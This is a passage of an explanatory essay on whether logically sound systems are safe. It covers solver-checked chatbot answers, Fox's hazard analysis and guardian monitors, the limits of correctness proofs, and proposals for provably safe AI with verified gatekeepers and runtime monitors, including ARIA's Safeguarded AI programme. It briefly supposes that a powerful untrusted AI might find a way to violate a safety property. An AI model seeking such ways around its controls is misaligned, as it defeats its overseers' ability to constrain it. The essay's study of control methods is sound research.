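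Amazon's figure is also for a single check, whereas a chatbot can use the solver's feedback to revise an answer and submit it again. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. Revision makes the service much more useful but also gives wrong answers more chances to pass. If a wrong answer had a 1.8% chance of passing each check, independently, it would have about a 7% chance of passing at least one of four. Real revisions aren't independent, and many turn a wrong answer into a right one. An and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds on their main dataset, which includes 14 questions that the documents don't answer. One of these got an approved answer, compared with 9 to 14 under the other methods they tried.

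"Soundness" has a third meaning in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (Valiant, 2026). Valiant proposes a way for language models to learn rules and chain them together with a provable lower bound on the accuracy of the conclusion. For two rules that are each 90% accurate, for example, the lower bound might be 80%, the same as Adams's bound. The guarantee is probabilistic and assumes that new cases resemble the ones the model learned from.

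A sound conclusion can mislead a reader even when the translation is perfect. If Ann's record lists an allergy to penicillins, then "Ann is allergic to penicillins or latex" follows from it, and a solver would accept it. A doctor reading it will probably think that nobody knows which of the two she is allergic to. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that logical fact-checkers miss such statements by design. They suggest using language models to look for them, because the models tend to draw the same unsupported inferences as people.

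### Cheap to write, slow to check

Language models have made rules cheaper to write. Software by An and colleagues produced 1,467 rules from a 274-page document. Project Halo's teams spent about $10,000 per page of chemistry, and at that price 274 pages would have cost about $2.7 million. The output isn't equivalent, since Halo's teams also tested their rules and used them to answer exam questions. But a company that could never have paid for a hand-written knowledge base can now get a first draft.

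The company still needs an expert to check whether the draft is correct. Reading 1,467 rules at five minutes each would take about 120 hours, and checking the 25,000 facts that cost $10.50 would take more than 400 hours at one minute each. This is far less work than writing everything by hand, but it makes up most of the remaining cost.

Reading rules one at a time also misses mistakes in how they combine. An and colleagues describe an airline's policy that first refuses refunds to passengers who didn't travel although their flight operated, then lists exceptions, such as passengers the airline refused to let board. The language model wrote both parts as ordinary rules and didn't add the exceptions to the first, so the solver reported that the situation of a passenger who was denied boarding was impossible. Yet each rule matches a sentence in the policy. Catala's developers designed their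 language to address this problem, which recurs when a model writes plain "if ... then" rules.

Experts spent several hours correcting the airline's rules with the help of such reports. Before the corrections, the service approved 2 of 18 bad answers and 11 of 44 good ones. Afterwards it approved none of the bad answers and 20 of the good ones. The improvement is encouraging, but only about a third of the test cases were new to the people who made the corrections. And with just 18 bad answers in the test, the true rate at which the service approves bad answers could still be up to about 15%.

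The solver can reduce the experts' work by generating test cases from the rules, so that the experts judge concrete examples instead of formulas. But like the earlier checkers, it can't generate a case about something the rules never mention.

Mathematics is the most favorable case, because a checker can do nearly all of the reviewing. Once people have stated a theorem in Lean, a language model can look for a proof by any method, and Lean will reject every invalid step, so a bad guess wastes only computing time. *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration* (2026) cites a system that reached 95.08% on miniF2F, a standard collection of formally stated competition problems, with Lean certifying each accepted step. Skilled people used to spend a lot of time writing such proofs. A mathematician who trusts Lean doesn't have to read the proof, but she does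 have to check that the theorem and its definitions mean what she intended.

Expert systems benefit less from easier proofs, because most of the effort usually went into the premises rather than the derivations. A hospital that lets a model draft its prescribing rules still needs a pharmacist to read them and identify which are missing.

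## Is a sound system also a safe one?

Suppose a pharmacist has corrected every rule she can find in the prescribing system, and a verified checker accepts every derivation. The system could still harm a patient. John Fox, who joined the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in 1981 to work on medical AI, spent much of his career on this problem. A laboratory at the fund had popularized logic engineering, and Fox wanted developers to use formal methods. He also thought that they needed much more than logic. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

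1. A sound engine guarantees only that its conclusions follow from what people specified.
2. People can specify only the conditions and hazards they foresee.
3. Real environments are open, so things happen in them that nobody listed in advance.
4. A system that recommends actions has to weigh their costs and dangers, which deduction alone doesn't do.
5. A sound system can therefore be unsafe.

The first premise restates the soundness theorem. Fox defended the next two in a 1993 paper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, quotes that paper at length in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. Fox wrote that soundness "can only be as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate" what may happen during use. In a closed system, the designer could in principle know everything that affects performance, but Fox held that every system is open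 to some degree. For example, a passing hardware fault may corrupt the data, a user may make a mistake, or two versions of the software may not work together. Testing, formal verification and fault-tolerant design have the same problem, because they all require designers to predict the circumstances of use long in advance.

How much this matters depends on how open the environment is. Cedar's authorizer handles requests in a form its developers fixed, while a hospital ward can produce combinations of illness, treatment and human error that nobody has seen.

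Fox also regarded soundness as necessary for safety, but this is true of only some parts of a system. The part that can block a dangerous action must be reliable. For example, ELEKTRA's safety bag can stop a dangerous railway command even if the control program that issued it is full of errors.

### From a conclusion to a decision

In the journal editorial *Safe expert systems*, Fox (1990) called inference "only part of the story" in any practical application. A doctor also has to consider the possible downsides of each action, how much she needs to know before acting, and what to do if new information arrives.

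The fourth premise is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose Ann's allergy record rests on a rash she had as a child, and her doctor thinks there is a 10% chance that she is really allergic. Amoxicillin would certainly cure her, but a reaction would do 100 points of harm. Another drug is safe but fails 20% of the time. A failure does 10 points of harm if the infection is mild and 500 if it threatens her life. A skin test would settle the question, but waiting for it does 1 point of harm in the mild case and 20 in the serious one. The numbers are invented, but they give an expected harm for each option:

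| Option | Mild infection | Life-threatening infection |
|---|---|---|
| Give amoxicillin now | 10% × 100 = 10 | 10% × 100 = 10 |
| Give the other drug now | 20% × 10 = 2 | 20% × 500 = 100 |
| Test first, then choose | 1 + 10% × 2 = 1.2 | 20 + 10% × 100 = 30 |

The doctor should test before giving amoxicillin if the infection is mild, but give it at once if the infection is life-threatening. The prescribing system has the same facts and rules in both cases, so it derives "unsafe" and withholds amoxicillin each time. A developer could add rules about serious infections, but she would have to weigh the harms herself before writing them, and a soundness proof can't show whether she did so correctly.

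Fox didn't think adding decision theory, the mathematics behind this table, would be enough either, because it only covers choosing among options that someone has already listed. A good doctor also notices that a decision is needed, works out what kind of decision it is, and thinks of options that weren't on the list. Fox concluded that even a clever combination of logical and probabilistic inference was not an adequate basis for fully autonomous decisions.

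### Hazard analysis, guardians and human override

Fox and Thomson (2003) accepted in *Clinical Decision Support Systems* that software can check a medical knowledge base for contradictions and gaps. But nobody can prove that the knowledge base is clinically complete or objectively correct, because it can only record current professional and scientific opinion. A system that works exactly as its designers intended can therefore still give bad advice, for example to a patient with an unusual combination of conditions.

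Their first remedy is a hazard and operability analysis, or HAZOP, a systematic search for ways in which using the system could cause harm. A short version at the start of development assigns the system to one of four tentative risk levels:

| Level | What could go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The advice itself causes significant, avoidable harm | The system recommends a drug that is dangerous for this patient |
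| 2 | The advice is harmless, but the system overlooks something that needs treatment | It ignores an illness the patient already had |
| 3 | The system fails to anticipate a later problem | It doesn't inform other staff about an action |
| 4 | Nothing that affects the patient's health | |

The prescribing system belongs at level 1. For the first three levels, Fox and Thomson recommend a full HAZOP, in which each hazard creates an obligation that the designers must meet and then test. Applied to the prescribing system, one entry might look like this:

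- **Hazard:** the engine treats a blank allergy record as proof that the patient has no allergy.
- **Obligation:** the system must not recommend a penicillin unless someone has asked the patient about allergies.
- **Design change:** rule 2 requires a recorded "no allergy to this class".
- **Test:** run the system on patients with blank records and confirm that it recommends no penicillin.

The developers collect the hazards, the design changes and the arguments for them in a document called a safety case. A soundness proof could be one piece of evidence in it.

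Fox and Thomson expected this analysis to miss some hazards, so they also wanted protection while the system runs. A "guardian" function monitors for unusual events and can intervene if an action looks inappropriate or nobody has responded to a hazard. In Ann's hospital, a guardian might hold any order for penicillin if her notes mention a past reaction, whether the software or a doctor placed it. The system would also keep a log of the data and decisions, which Colorado's benefits system lacked. In the editorial, Fox also asked for a skilled supervisor to have overriding control wherever practical.

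All these remedies depend partly on foresight. A HAZOP team can list only hazards somebody thinks of, and a guardian that reads a false allergy record will repeat the engine's mistake. A supervisor may accept bad advice out of automation bias, as eligibility workers did in Colorado. The remedies help most when they fail in different circumstances, for instance when the guardian reads the nurses' notes and the engine reads the allergy table. Fox and Thomson didn't measure how much harm such methods prevent. Their modest goal was to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and they warned that overly strict rules would discourage useful systems.

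#### Why suppliers didn't adopt them

In 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, interviewed Fox for MIRI's *John Fox on AI safety*. In the early 1990s Fox had set up a project called RED ("Rigorously Engineered Decisions") to design systems that people could trust with safety-critical decisions. He had assumed that AI developers would accept a duty of care to everyone their products might affect, as the makers of drugs and medical equipment have to. He now called this assumption naive, saying that suppliers concentrated on getting and keeping customers and that "safety always takes a back seat".

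Fox offered no survey to support this account of his own field, but the incentives he described are plausible. Thorough testing costs a drug company a lot of money and may show that its drug doesn't work, which is why governments require the tests. Fox thought AI would probably need similar regulation.

Safety cases have since become more common in discussions of AI governance. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that classical safety cases assume a precise specification, predictable behavior, and hazards that engineers can identify in advance. A hand-written expert system meets these assumptions fairly well. But developers of systems based on language models often discover what the model can do only after training it, and an outside supplier may update the model without notice. If a hospital uses such a model to translate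 doctors' questions into logic, an update could make the system's safety case out of date even if none of the rules has changed.

### What a correctness proof is about

Brian Cantwell Smith argued in 1985 that a correctness proof relates a program to a model, not to the world. If the model leaves out something important, a program can meet its specification and still fail.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a tool called PropCheck to verify that bugs in the onboard software would not make the rover fail. The verification didn't cover the physical landing, or even a short circuit in the computer that ran the software. Dickson reports that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that programming and software failures account for roughly 20% of the risk.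 If proofs had removed all of that risk and changed nothing else, the failure rate would have dropped from 50% to about 40%.

Supporters of proof can reply that saving one mission in ten is a large benefit, and that a proof can exclude errors that tests are very unlikely to find. A commenter in *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, a discussion of Muehlhauser's essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the second point with quicksort, a common sorting method. Quicksort usually takes about *n* log₂ *n* steps to sort a list of *n* items, but on a few unusual lists it takes about *n*². For a million items, that is about 20 million steps in the usual case and a trillion in the slow one. A tester who tries 1,000 random lists will almost certainly see only the fast case, but an attacker who studies the program can construct a slow list and use it to overload the system. Anyone who tries to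 prove that the program is fast on every list will find that they can't.

Larger systems provide some evidence too. HACMS, a research program run by the American military agency DARPA, put formally verified software into real vehicles and had experts attack it. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, that verified components such as the operating-system kernel seL4 withstood sustained attack, including on a manned helicopter. Because of their cost, such proofs have usually been limited to small, critical parts of a system. A 1995 review by Bowen and Hinchey, cited in MIRI's essay, found that even in CICS, a famous success for formal methods, developers had applied them to only about a tenth of the system.

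### Are 100,000 rules still transparent?

Another argument for logic is that a system is easier to make reliable when people can inspect its rules. Muehlhauser's 2013 essay summarises this as a common view among researchers. Testing a system from the outside gives some confidence in it, but reviewers who can see how it works can check it in more ways. A developer can search a set of axioms for contradictions and see what role each statement plays, whereas a neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that mean little to a reader.

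Muehlhauser then asked whether this advantage survives as systems grow. A logical system with 200 rules may be easier to understand than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with numbers for how each depends on others. He was less sure that the logical system would still be easier to understand with 100,000 rules than the network with 100,000 nodes. He wrote that one can at least query the network for what it "believes" about a topic, which isn't necessarily possible with the logical system.

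Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about this. One replied that a user can query a logical system for what it can prove about X, but can query the network about X only if it contains a node that means exactly X and the user knows which node that is. Another pointed out that a Bayesian network can answer many questions that don't correspond to a single node, such as how probable A is given B. Both kinds of system can therefore answer questions about X, although a large logical system may run out of time, as Cyc's general prover did.

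Nobody could understand the whole system the way a reader can understand the two prescribing rules. Reading 100,000 rules at five minutes each would take about 8,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work. If half of them changed every year, as XCON's did, two people would have to read full-time just to keep up. They would still miss most of the possible interactions between rules, since 100,000 rules form about five billion pairs.

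A doctor who wants to know why the system called a drug unsafe still has to read only the derivation of that answer. In a large expert system, logic mostly makes it easier to trace an error that someone has already noticed, and is much less useful for showing that there are no others.

People's tools also affect how much they can see, as Muehlhauser suspected. Rector's team, for example, needed a classifier to trace many of the errors in SNOMED CT.

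One LessWrong commenter argued that readable code makes reviewers worse. If a programmer names a function after one calculation and later uses it for two others, a reviewer who trusts the name won't test the others. The same could happen with a predicate called "AllergicTo" that some nurses use to record nausea. The commenter preferred having two teams build the system separately and test each other's version without seeing the code. But such tests can miss rare failures that a proof would rule out, as the quicksort example shows.

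Another commenter treated transparency as only a means to safety and suggested verifying a complex system layer by layer, or designing it so that its results are easy to check. The derivation checkers described earlier take the second approach.

### Proposals for AI with proved safety

Some researchers want to apply the same idea to AI systems far more capable than any expert system. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, start from the fact that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. Proofs are also cheap to check. The proof checker for MetaMath, a large library of formal mathematics, has only about 300 lines of code. So people could use programs written by an AI they don't trust, as follows:

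1. People, with help from AI, write a specification, for example that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials.
2. The AI writes a program together with a proof that it meets the specification. This is called proof-carrying code.
3. Secure hardware checks the proof and refuses to run the program if the proof fails.

They would extend this to physical devices. A machine that makes DNA, for instance, would not operate without a proof of safety.

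Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety the only path to controllable AI of human level or above. They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find it. The argument works for a computer that the axioms describe completely, because the theorem then guarantees that some possible run of the computer violates the property. For a drone over a city, the theorem guarantees only that the axioms allow a situation in which the property fails. That situation might involve a bird that flies faster than sound, because nobody wrote an axiom to exclude one. A missing proof can therefore mean either that the drone is dangerous or that the axioms leave out relevant facts about the world.

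Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the model a more explicit role. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model, W, describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification, S, describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that other people can check.

If C describes the AI system, the strictest version of the guarantee is

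W ∪ C ⊨ S.

The world model does the job of a knowledge base, so the guarantee depends on W being true.

Dalrymple and colleagues include the risk of a false model in the calculation. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for *n* steps should meet it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^*n*.

With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is only about 37%. A controller that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps a day. To guarantee 99% safety for one day, its model can be wrong in at most about one step in 8.6 million. The formula is useful because it shows how accurate the model must be, but someone still has to estimate ε, which is hardest for situations that have never occurred.

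Human behavior is especially hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could instead contain a set of things people might do, and the verifier would have to prove the system safe for all of them. If the set is too small, it will leave out something that people actually do. If it is too large, the verifier may be unable to prove that a car is safe unless the car stays parked.

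### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson's main objection is that proofs about the physical world need models that nobody can build yet. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he argues, researchers would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading project simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

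Even a perfect model would need data about the person it was applied to. Researchers at Google mapped about one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this problem in a footnote and suggest inferring the missing data from observations, with cautious allowances for uncertainty. Dickson replies that collecting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a model.

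He adds that a proof describes only a machine's design, so the buyer would have to inspect the circuits of the machine she receives to be sure that they match the design and contain no defect or hidden back door. She can't inspect anything when she uses a chatbot over the internet.

One reply, printed with Dickson's essay on the Alignment Forum, is that he has chosen too strong a version of the proposals, because a DNA machine doesn't need a model of the human body to refuse known pathogens on a fixed list. That is a fair answer for those pathogens, which a program only has to recognise, but it doesn't help with a new virus, which is the case Dickson was describing.

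In another discussion of *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro replied that engineers don't have to verify every possible system, because they can design new ones whose safety they can prove. He was mainly concerned with protecting computers, cryptography and other infrastructure from attacks by AI. He also thought that physicists already have a complete theory of everyday phenomena that engineers can base their models on. Another participant objected that engineers usually have to fit their models to experiments, because nobody can calculate something like the freezing of water from fundamental physics alone.

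A software developer in the same discussion said that a programmer can prove her code never runs two motors in opposite directions, because the code and the specification describe the same machine. It is far harder to prove that her program won't trigger an unknown bug in a database somewhere on the internet, because she would first have to describe every way its actions could damage other people's systems. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behavior are fundamental and would remain even with better engineering.

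Dalrymple and colleagues have three answers to the claim that the world is too complex to model:

- A model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker but honest.
- An AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must be able to predict the world, so people should be able to build accurate models too.
- Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

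The second answer is the weakest. An attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. An AI's ability to predict may also lie in a neural network that nobody can turn into a readable model. The third answer is better, because making assumptions explicit is useful, as it is when a derivation lists its premises. But people can do that without claiming a guarantee. Dickson expects formal methods to keep making cars and drones safer, and objects mainly to using the word "guarantee" for what he considers an estimate. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likewise likes formal verification but thinks that many papers claim too much for it.

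### Where the work stands in 2026

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" as a research area, but acknowledges that world models with formal guarantees are still hard to construct. The best-known attempt to build the necessary tools is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple started it, and Ammann, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, now directs it. The original plan was to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in real industries. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers", which would check the AI's actions.

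The programme has changed a lot since it began in 2024. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped a competition to develop specialised AI for the project because general models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. It also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

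The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. One of Dalrymple's ideas is a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the internet. A call for proposals that closed in July 2026 had one track for teams that build and verify critical components and another for teams that attack them.

ARIA's new focus is on problems where Dickson's objections are weaker. A firewall handles digital messages in known formats, which engineers can describe much more exactly than a power grid or a patient. But ARIA's stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress and the lack of political agreement, so the change doesn't show that Dickson is right about physical models. ARIA still hopes to reach energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials, but the programme is due to end in 2027, and its plan describes goals more than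 results.

Ammann expects AI to take over much of the search for proofs. People would then mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions behind them, so she wants tools that help reviewers find unusual cases and hidden assumptions. She also plans monitors, much like Fox's guardians, that compare observations with the world model while a system runs. If a water plant's sensor reports a pressure that the model rules out, the monitor can warn the operators that the safety proof may no longer apply.
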